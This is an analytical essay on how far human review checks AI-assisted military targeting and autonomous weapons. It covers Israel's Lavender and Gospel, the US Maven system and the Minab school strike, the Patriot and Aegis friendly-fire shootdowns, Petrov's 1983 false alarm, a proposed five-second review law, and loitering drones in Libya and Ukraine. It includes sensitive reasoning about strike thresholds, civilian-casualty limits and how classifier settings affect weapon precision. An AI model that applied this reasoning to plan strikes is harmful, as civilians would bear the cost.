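Reviewing 1,000 targets for 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours, and reviewing them for 20 seconds each takes under six. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed Israel's target centre around the clock early in the war. If all of them reviewed targets for eight hours a day, together they would work 2,400 hours daily. The table applies that figure to a list as long as Lavender's.

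| Time per target | Work for 1,000 targets | Reviewers needed to finish 1,000 in a day | Time for 300 people to review 37,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 | Under 1 hour of one shift |
| 3 minutes | 50 hours | 7 | 0.8 days |
| 20 minutes | 333 hours | 42 | 5 days |
| 5 hours | 5,000 hours | 625 | 77 days |

The soldiers had other work, and some of them were not analysts. But even a third of them could have spent 20 minutes on every name and finished in a little over two weeks. A shortage of staff explains why the army did not prepare a five-hour file on each junior militant, but not why it spent only 20 seconds on a check. One of +972's sources said the reason was that a junior militant was not worth the manpower.

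More time to review a target helps only if the analyst has evidence to read. If only one informant has mentioned a man, adding staff won't satisfy a rule that requires two human sources. Applying such a rule would have shortened the list. The cadets in the aircraft experiment had no quota to fill, but B. said that superiors shouted at his unit for more targets.

Elliott applies similar arithmetic to lawyers. The Israeli air force announced that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that perhaps ten military lawyers were on shift, which would allow about 17 minutes of one lawyer's time per target, and he finds diligent review at that pace implausible. In a published reply, Cox, a former American military lawyer, objected that a lawyer need not review every file in large-scale combat. Cox had averted civilian deaths by spotting problems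 in such files, but he considered reviewing every file a best practice for quieter wars.

Elliott answered that Israel had no ground troops in Gaza then, so few of the targets can have been urgent. Some were probably in the target bank already and needed only an updated check. The officers say the army adopted Lavender's lists only after this period, so the pace of the first 100 hours is weak evidence about Lavender itself.

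Gospel increased the number of targets nominated. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. Reviewing 100 targets a day for five hours each would take 63 people working eight-hour days. By 2 November 2023 the army credited Gospel with helping it strike 12,000 targets, about 460 a day since the war began. Reviewing each of those for five hours would have taken nearly all the working time of the 300 soldiers.

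### Maven and the war with Iran

American forces use the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, to help planners identify targets. It combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000 support staff.

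This comparison covers staff numbers and speed but includes no error rate for either group. If 2,000 people worked on 1,000 targets over a 12-hour day, each target would get 24 hours of staff time. With 20 people, it would get about 14 minutes. Much of the older cell's work may have been copying and passing on messages, which software can do without loss. But cutting the staff a hundredfold may also remove the people who would have noticed an out-of-date file.

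The United States relied on Maven when it and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command reportedly used the system to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets.

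Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that artificial intelligence helped staff process vast amounts of information, while humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. A commander with that authority can still approve a target because of a wrong entry in a database.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that they killed 123 children, and a UN-backed fact-finding mission put the total death toll at more than 150. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces, but weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess.

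The Pentagon has not released its investigation. The reported findings come from a September 2026 Bloomberg article that relied on anonymous officials. Several newspapers have summarised the article, but their summaries are not independent confirmation.

The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound, and the American targeting database still listed it as a military site. Satellite pictures had shown changes for almost a decade, including walls, separate entrances and a playground. An intelligence analyst noticed some of them as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database.

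Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that staff had also used Maven to prepare target lists in minutes, work that could previously take hours. The Pentagon had cut the teams that map where civilians are and propose less dangerous ways to strike, and no member of those teams reviewed the site.

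On this account, artificial intelligence contributed to the strike because people trusted it. Nothing in the reporting shows that a classifier mistook the school for a barracks or that software chose the school on its own. The staff seem to have made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the entry was sound. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

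After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. If Maven lacked that function in February, the staff were relying on a check it did not have. The new function has reportedly found some anomalies.

Human review could probably have prevented the attack because, unlike an officer comparing two blurred faces, an analyst with a recent satellite picture would have seen a playground. Talbert suggests that whoever authorises a strike should first state in one sentence why the target qualifies. At Minab the stated reason could have been "Revolutionary Guards facility", copied from the database, so the rule would have helped only if it also required someone to look at the picture.

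*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), published in March before Bloomberg's account, reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the Minab strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The later findings suggest an older danger, because a missile can accurately hit the wrong place without any autonomy in choosing its target. The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, as having achieved nothing for human rights.

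### Limits that commanders set

Before an analyst opens a file, commanders have decided how sure the army must be and how many bystanders a strike may kill. +972's sources said the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant early in the war. B. recalled that the army later lowered the limit to five, which made it hard to attack a man whose whole family was at home, and then raised it again.

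An Israeli military spokesman denied that any member of Hamas was "automatically approved for attack with an expected 15-20 casualties", according to The Washington Times (2024). The denial concerns automatic approval, so it does not rule out that officers could approve strikes up to such a limit. The army also says it assesses harm separately for each strike.

Suppose an army attacks 1,000 listed people, 900 of them militants, and each strike kills the listed person and as many bystanders as the limit allows. Perfect reviewers would remove the 100 wrong names and prevent the strikes on those people. The table gives the number of civilians killed under three limits.

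| Bystanders allowed per strike | Civilians killed without review | Civilians killed with perfect review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15,100 | 13,500 |
| 5 | 5,100 | 4,500 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 |

With a limit of 15, even a reviewer who never makes a mistake prevents only about a tenth of the civilian deaths, while lowering the limit to five prevents two-thirds of them without any review. Real strikes often kill fewer people than the limit allows, so these totals are upper bounds. The reviewer matters most when the limit is close to zero, as it typically was for low-level targets in the American campaign against Islamic State. According to +972, General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, had to ask the head of Central Command for special permission to carry out a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

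The limit also implies a value for B, the harm of leaving a target alone. At 90 per cent precision, a limit of 15 allows a strike to kill 15.1 civilians on average for 0.9 militants, or nearly 17 civilians per militant. A commander who approves such strikes is acting as if leaving one junior militant alive were at least as bad as killing nearly 17 civilians, and the analyst who listens for a man's voice has no say in that judgement.

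Lowering the threshold works in the same way. B. said that on days without enough high-rated targets his unit attacked people with lower ratings. Suppose this doubles a list from 18,500 names to 37,000 and precision falls from 90 to 80 per cent. Of the 18,500 added names, 12,950 are militants, or 70 per cent. The reviewer gets no sign that the added names are three times as likely to be wrong as the earlier ones.

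Officers far below the high command made some of these decisions. One officer told +972 that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

A soldier told the Post that his unit used another threshold in a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts divided the number of phones connecting to a nearby mast by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The count missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was flat. If the analysts applied the district's average to each building, the software would also have shown a green light for a crowded house in a mostly empty district.

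## Air defence and missile warning

Commanders who work from target lists can decide how long a review lasts, but in air defence the speed of the incoming weapon limits the time. Armed forces have therefore for decades used systems that can fire on their own under human supervision. The American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) notes in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the older systems follow fixed rules instead of learning from data, so engineers can trace afterwards why a system fired. Investigators can therefore tell the machine's errors from the crew's more easily than they could with a neural network.

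### What the operator can stop

Patriot, a US Army system, combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers to defend an area against aircraft and missiles. Aegis does similar work aboard US Navy ships. Each follows objects on radar as "tracks" and labels them friend, unknown or hostile, partly by sending a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), that friendly aircraft answer automatically. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the settings of the two systems, and the table summarises the comparison.

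| What the machine does | Patriot setting | Aegis setting | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows tracks | Manual identification | Manual identification | Labels each track |
| Labels tracks | Automatic identification | Identification doctrine | Can rely on the label or check it |
| Picks out threats | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine | Must order the launch |
| Fires | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine | Can halt the engagement |

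In the third row, a person still orders the launch but may base that decision on the machine's label. In the last row, the person is on the loop.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who has worked on air defence for more than 35 years, describes Patriot's automatic mode as nearly all-or-none. Operators can halt an engagement or abort a missile in flight, but they have few ways to influence how the system chooses targets. The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

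The Phalanx is one of the ships' close-in guns described earlier. Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles, shoot down rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles within milliseconds, according to ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*. A grenade flying at 200 metres a second from a launcher 100 metres away arrives in half a second, which leaves the crew no time to review the interception.

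### The supervisor's seconds

A supervisor's time starts when the radar detects a threat and ends when the system must fire to stop it. If R is the detection range, r the latest firing range and v the closing speed, the time available is:

t = (R − r) / v

The table assumes a detection range of 12 km and a latest firing range of 4 km. These figures are illustrative and do not describe a particular weapon.

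| Closing speed | Time available | Time per missile if five arrive together | Detection range needed for 27 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 27 seconds | 5 seconds | 12 km |
| 600 m/s | 13 seconds | 3 seconds | 20 km |
| 2,000 m/s | 4 seconds | Under 1 second | 57 km |

The latest firing range, r, also grows with the threat's speed, v, because the threat keeps coming while the interceptor flies out to meet it. If an interceptor travels at speed u and must hit the threat at least a distance m away, it needs m/u seconds to get there. The threat covers vm/u in that time, so r = m(1 + v/u). With m at 2 km and u at 1,000 metres a second, r is 2.6 km for a threat at 300 metres a second and 6 km for one at 2,000. The faster threat then leaves three seconds instead of four.

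All these times are upper limits, because the system uses some of the seconds to classify the track and the supervisor uses some to notice it and work out what is happening. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise such systems reliably, but he accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who insisted on approving every shot.

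### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The system's criteria covered such missiles worldwide, and the Tornado matched them as it began its descent. The crew did not know that their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had a fault, probably a power failure. The battery queried the aircraft, got no reply and fired in self-defence, killing both men aboard.

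The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction, which includes the missile's flight. ARI says less than ten seconds passed between detection and impact and cites Hawley, but his *Patriot Wars* gives no such figure. According to FlightGlobal, the battery fired from a range of 25 km. To cover that distance in ten seconds, a missile would have to fly at more than two kilometres a second, which is faster than a Patriot missile flies. The inquiry's figure is the most credible, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American witnesses.

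A minute was long enough for the crew to doubt the label, but they had little to check it against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. According to FlightGlobal, they were also monitoring up to 50 tracks. The inquiry concluded that if they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have helped even without further thought from the crew. But they believed that a missile was coming straight at them, in which case waiting could have killed them.

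After this loss, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but put the launchers on standby, so that someone had to bring them to "ready" before the system could fire. Early in April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but the first available launcher fired at once. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

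Hawley does not say how many seconds the crews had. The Army's board of inquiry wanted to reprimand the director for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley considered hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew they had fired at an aircraft. The case is weak evidence about how people judge targets, because the director did not know he was making the decision. The extra human step failed because the word "ready" had a different meaning in the software than he understood.

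American Patriot batteries fired on 11 targets in that war, nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, a precision of 82 per cent. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights in the same period. If each flight gave Patriot one chance to make a mistake, it made about one mistake per 20,500 flights. To reach 99 per cent precision against the same nine missiles, it would have needed an error rate below one in 450,000. Because friendly flights far outnumbered Iraqi missiles, even very rare errors made up a large share of all launches. The same base-rate problem causes many of the false alerts in face recognition.

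The Board found that the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. It recommended giving operators more control. It also reported that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. Better identification would have prevented the first shootdown even if the crew had behaved the same way.

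Training had made Patriot crews unlikely to veto an engagement. British investigators wrote that the Army trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Army admitted in a briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded officers' skill at keeping track of everything else in the air. Hawley's earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), adds that operational tests had already revealed misclassified tracks, but crew training never covered this. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The Army later taught operators to question the system's labels, but by 2017 it had not lengthened their training much, and Hawley reported that similar mistakes still happened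 in tests.

### The Navy's preference for people

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita contrast the Army's habits with the Navy's. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default for Patriot. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells crews to have aircraft look at a contact that does not answer. But if time is short, crews must assume that the contact is an enemy, the same assumption the Patriot crew made about the Tornado.

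The Navy's approach also failed. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft, and the ship fired. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

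Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat this as a case of bias against automation. But they write only that the crew "did not seem to recognize" the correct information, which is different from seeing it and rejecting it. Frightened people who expected an attack may have misread a display they trusted. The case does show that human control can introduce an error that the machine did not make. The crew in effect created an alert that the machine had not raised, as ShotSpotter's reviewers can also do.

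The comparison is suggestive but cannot show which approach is safer. It does not include how many friendly aircraft each service's crews correctly spared, and the two systems protect different things in different surroundings. The Navy's manual dates from three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it may reflect lessons from that disaster rather than the training the ship's crew had received.

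The problem recurred on 22 December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The two airmen in the downed jet ejected and survived. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), the crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, and the Navy later spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The Washington Examiner reports that investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". Defense Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that people on board ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The captain had the authority to stop the engagement, but he had lost track of the situation and his team could not help him regain a clear picture of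 it.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the command centre for early-warning satellites when the system reported the launch of one American nuclear missile and then four more. Petrov correctly judged that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. No missiles arrived, and investigators later traced the warning to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes the tension of that month, when the Soviet Union feared retaliation for shooting down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

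In later interviews Petrov gave several reasons for his doubt. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radars showed nothing. To illustrate the first reason with invented numbers, suppose he put the chance of an attack that night at 1 in 10,000, and a launch warning was 1,000 times as likely during an attack as on an ordinary night. The warning would raise the chance to about 9 per cent. If only one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually showed few, the chance would drop to about 0.2 per cent. Knowledge from outside the sensor can therefore outweigh a high-confidence warning.

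Petrov also had advantages that a Patriot crew lacks. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so he had minutes to decide, and a second kind of sensor would soon show whether the attack was real. He could not launch anything himself. He could only advise the people who would have made that decision, and nobody knows what they would have done if he had confirmed the attack. He later admitted that he had been far from certain. One correct guess does not show how often officers in his position would have guessed correctly, and a colleague who trusted the satellites would have been following instructions.

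### Five seconds by law

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack, so that a human supervisor has time to consider it. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, if they notified Congress. The plan exempts defensive systems that cannot wait, such as Trophy, Iron Fist and guns that shoot down rockets and mortar rounds. ARI also wants developers to document a system's training data and known failures before the Pentagon buys it.

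The figure comes mostly from research on drivers. ARI cites a 2017 laboratory study by Lu, Coster and de Winter of people taking over from an automated car. By ARI's reading, drivers with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of the traffic. More time improved their understanding up to about seven seconds, after which it levelled off. However, a driver sees a familiar scene and mainly has to notice where the other cars are, while an operator judging a radar track must decide what an unseen object is, and the evidence may not be on the screen.

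ARI bases its upper limit for the pause on combat identification research, in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made people worse at telling friend from foe. Those delays made the information out of date, whereas a pause during which the display keeps updating could improve identification, as it probably would have for the Tornado. The research therefore gives little reason to keep the pause short.

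ARI's own *Hands on the Trigger* also implies that five seconds is too short, since it argues that an operator cannot process and override a recommendation when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less. ARI replies that the minimum makes good judgement possible but does not guarantee it, and that training and better displays are also needed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, 12 times the minimum, and still fired. In Hua, Hancock and Carragher's face-matching experiment, people given ten seconds were still misled by wrong advice.

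The exclusions are a harder problem because they depend partly on what the target is. ARI's examples include "other inbound intercepts". In 2003 Patriot classified both friendly aircraft as incoming missiles, so on a natural reading the exclusion would have covered both launches. The rule would therefore not apply when the system mistakes an aircraft for a missile. Congress could avoid this by excluding only weapons that cannot reach a crewed aircraft, though Patriot would then need a waiver to defend at full speed against ballistic missiles.

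The five-second minimum would often change little for deliberate attacks. An Israeli officer described spending 20 seconds on each name from the Lavender list, which is four times the minimum. The minimum would matter more for weapons that otherwise fire without approval, since ARI intends human approval to be the normal case and full autonomy an exception that someone must justify. To achieve that, the law would have to state what happens if nobody answers within five seconds, because a rule that then let the weapon fire would only delay it.

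The main objection to the proposed minimum review time is that China or Russia could field weapons that do not wait for review. ARI replies that American forces already live with delays, such as slow data links, and that Patriot and Aegis give supervisors a few seconds. The first reply is weak because a slow link delays the picture and leaves the operator less time to review it. If the second is right, existing review times may already be shorter than the proposed minimum.

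How much a delay matters depends on the target. In five seconds, a truck at 20 metres a second moves 100 metres, and a drone overhead can still follow it. In the same time, a missile at 2,000 metres a second covers 10 km, more than the 8 km band in the earlier illustration. Talbert makes a similar distinction, accepting machine speed against missiles and drone swarms but wanting deliberate strikes to stay slow enough for a commander to judge them. An adversary gains little from attacking a parked launcher five seconds sooner, but in a duel between two aircraft that can see each other, the side that waits may not get to fire.

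## Weapons that choose a target after launch

Patriot and Phalanx guard a known place, and a supervisor can usually order them to hold fire. Other weapons fly to an area, search for a target and may lose contact with the people who launched them.

### What people decide and what the weapon decides

Before launch, people choose the class of target, such as tanks or radars, the area to search and the hours during which the weapon may attack. If the weapon uses a classifier, they also set its threshold. After launch, the weapon determines whether an object belongs to the class, whether to attack it and whether to break off the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls the stored description of the class a "target profile" in a 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

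Choosing which class of target a weapon may attack takes judgment. The Ukrainian company ZIR System sells a module that recognises infantry, trucks, tanks and artillery, as well as civilian cars and minivans, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. If soldiers travel in ordinary minivans, someone has to decide whether minivans are targets, and a more accurate classifier doesn't remove the need for that decision.

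The choice of search area can matter more than the quality of the software. Suppose a drone attacks the first vehicle it flags, and its classifier flags 80 per cent of military trucks and 1 per cent of civilian vehicles. On a supply road where one vehicle in five is a military truck, the flagged vehicle has a 95 per cent chance of being one. On a road further back, where one vehicle in 200 is a military truck, the chance falls to 29 per cent. The person who sets the search area therefore does part of a reviewer's job in an advisory system. A long search weakens this control, because soldiers may leave and residents return while the drone searches.

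A weapon can break off an attack only for reasons its designers foresaw. It may turn away if the target's match score drops below the threshold, but it will not respond to a bus that stops beside a military truck unless another part of its program checks for buses.

### Three designs

The oldest of the three designs is the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s to attack air-defence radars by homing in on their signals. Crews launch it from the ground towards an area where it can circle for up to nine hours, according to an article from The Verge that Rešlová reprints. Radar crews switch their sets off when they expect an attack, but the Harpy can stay in the air until they switch them back on. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, told The Verge that a child in the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack. The Harpy is more likely to attack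 a radar that serves civilian aircraft or has people living next to it, because it can't detect either from the signal.

The second design is the target lock, in which software finishes an attack on something that a pilot has marked. CSIS's interviewees described one such system, VGI-9, as among the most widely used targeting systems in Ukraine. The pilot switches on the lock and can still make small corrections while the link lasts. The software only has to track the marked object from one frame to the next, so it doesn't need to be able to recognize a tank.

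In the third design, a drone searches an area with an image classifier and attacks something that scores above the threshold. The company behind the ZIR module is working towards drones that find and attack targets in a set zone without communication. Its software already detects targets automatically and locks onto them from about a kilometre away.

| Design | What people choose | What the software works out | What starts the attack | Typical mistake |
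|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing on a signature (Harpy) | Type of radar, area, time | Whether such a radar is transmitting | The radar's own signal | A civilian radar, or people living beside a military one |
| Lock on a marked target (VGI-9) | The individual target | Where the marked object is now | The pilot's switch | The lock slips, or bystanders arrive after the link fails |
| Search with an image classifier | Classes, area, time, threshold | Whether an object belongs to a listed class | A score above the threshold | An object that looks like a target |

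The threshold decides whether the weapon attacks only when a classifier searches for its own target. The false alarm rate f then becomes the rate at which the weapon tries to destroy the wrong things. A Harpy also needs a setting for how closely a signal must match, but few innocent objects pass because things like farm trucks don't emit radar pulses. A badly tuned tracker may lose a marked truck, but a person has already judged that the truck was worth attacking.

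### What a strike leaves behind

A drone flown by a pilot, one locked on to a target and one using a classifier all look the same from the outside in their final dive. Kallenborn said that a Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually", because autonomy is a matter of programming. Video of the attack doesn't help much, because a square drawn around a truck may mean that the pilot agreed to a target the software proposed, or that nobody was watching.

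Wreckage shows what a drone could do, but not which mode its crew selected on a given day. Establishing that would take the flight log, the software settings or the crew's orders, which armies rarely release. Russian technicians, for example, examined a damaged Ukrainian Bumblebee, a semi-autonomous attack drone, and reported on its circuit boards and chips, according to VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*. One company may also offer several modes on similar hardware. The Fourth Law sells a lock-on module and told CSIS that it was testing automatic target recognition, after which it hopes pilots will only have to launch the drone and mark a point on the map.

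### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The evidence for the most cited case of an autonomous attack is two sentences in a 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors an arms embargo. Describing an offensive that forces of the UN-recognised government began in March 2020, the panel wrote that remotely piloted drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Kargu-2 is a quadcopter that dives into its target. The panel said it was programmed so that it could attack without a data connection to an operator, "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

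Several publications then suggested that robots might have hunted people on their own for the first time, but the panel doesn't go that far. The word "or" leaves open which kind of drone made any given attack, and the passage names no particular strike or victim. The sentence about programming has no footnote. The panel's phrase "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, though the article in The Verge applied it to his troops.

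A lock-on drone can also attack without a connection, since it keeps flying towards a truck its operator has marked when the link drops. Only the word "find" in the UN report suggests that the drone searches for its own targets. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" in a brochure, for use against vehicles and people. After the UN report, EurAsian Times quoted STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, as saying that an operator presses a button. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* carries a similar denial from İsmail Demir, then Turkey's chief of defence procurement. Neither the brochure nor the denials are strong evidence, because STM wrote the brochure to sell the drone and the denials were meant to protect its reputation.

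There is good evidence that Kargu-2s were in Libya, since the panel lists their transfer by Turkey as a breach of the embargo. They may well have been able to choose targets, but it is unproven that any of them did. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, reached much the same view in The Verge. He also noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it harder to attribute deaths to any one weapon.

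The panel also lists a Harpy among the weapons that reached the government's side, but does not name the state that supplied it. Launching it against a radar would have been a clearer case of a weapon choosing its own target than anything the panel reports about the Kargu-2.

### Machine vision in Ukraine and Russia

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. Both had worked since at least mid-2023 on machine vision to lock drones onto targets, but a person still had to pick the target because the drones could not tell targets apart by themselves.

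The technology also failed often. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 lock onto an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment into a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" in May 2025. He said his drones had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise a target at 500 metres. But CSIS puts the average range of automatic recognition in combat at one kilometre. Cheap analogue cameras may explain part of the difference.

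The institute reported one apparent exception. On 18 May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist described a Russian drone that flies in small swarms and recognises its companions by their coloured wings. It reportedly detects, classifies and selects targets and does not need an operator to authorise the strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups of two to six. If the description is right, these drones are of the third design, but it comes from the side under attack, and the institute doesn't say how the specialist established that nobody approved the strikes.

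Ukraine made a similar claim that month, when its digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that a new carrier drone could find targets up to 300 kilometres away and strike them with two smaller drones. The institute considered it unclear how autonomous either project really was. At about the same time, CSIS found that human operators still made the decision to attack. It counted 10,000 drones with artificial intelligence among Ukraine's 2024 purchases, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones built that year.

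Evidence from 2026 points to wider use of these weapons, but analysts disagree about whether software or a person chooses the target. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, cites Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes, who says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use software trained on thousands of hours of battlefield video to direct them onto military targets as they find them. The Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, in *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, reports a different account from Zhluktenko, the Ukrainian drone analyst, who says the Hornet uses target lock, so a person picks what it attacks.

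Both men could be right. A Hornet has a satellite link, so its software might find a truck and show it to a distant operator, who then marks it. The drone may also have more than one mode. Zhluktenko's regiment flies drones in combat, so he is better placed to know the usual practice, though as a serving soldier he has reasons to stress human control. An expert interviewed by UNN in September said that software selects the targets in practically every video that Ukrainian drone units release of long-range strikes on Russian supply vehicles, but videos, as explained above, are poor evidence of whether a person or software chose the target.

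McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years. Both sides use lock-on drones daily. Drones that search for and choose their own targets are probably in combat use, at least in trials, but no public source shows how often they attack without human approval.

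### Border guns and thinner reports

Sentry guns use similar software but watch a fixed strip of ground. South Korea has tested the SGR-A1, an armed turret that detects people with cameras, along the Demilitarized Zone. Press reports have said it can fire automatically, but its manufacturer has said it cannot fire without a soldier's decision. Israel's turrets along the Gaza fence send pictures to soldiers in a control room, who fire them remotely. If the manufacturer's account of the SGR-A1 is right, both are advisory systems. There is no well-documented case of either shooting someone on its own.

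Classification is easier on an empty border than on a road, because hardly any innocent people go there. Even so, a man walking south across the border from North Korea may be a soldier on a raid or a defector who wants to surrender. A program that detects people perfectly would score both men the same, so its score could not distinguish them.

The public record on autonomous weapons in Sudan and the Middle East is thin. In November 2026, Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency, cited Reuters as reporting that weapons with autonomous functions had raised concerns in both places and in Ukraine. The Khaama report describes no incident in Sudan or the Middle East, so it is not evidence that a weapon there chose its own target.

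### Success rates and who measured them

No one has published a hit rate and a false alarm rate for a drone that picks its own targets in combat. Nearly all the available figures come from manufacturers and users, and most are about how often drones reach a target that a pilot has already chosen.

| Published figure | System | Source of the figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20% of missions succeed, rising to 70–80% with autonomous navigation | Small Ukrainian attack drones | CSIS interviews with officials and makers | A controlled trial, and a count of wrong objects hit |
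| 10–15% typical, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | The same drones flown by hand | CSIS interviews with front-line operators | The numbers of flights |
| Accurate to about 90 cm, against targets moving at up to 64 km/h | ZIR module | CSIS's profile of the maker | Test conditions |
| More than 1,000 combat flights | Bumblebee | The maker's documents, according to VTC News | The number of successful flights |

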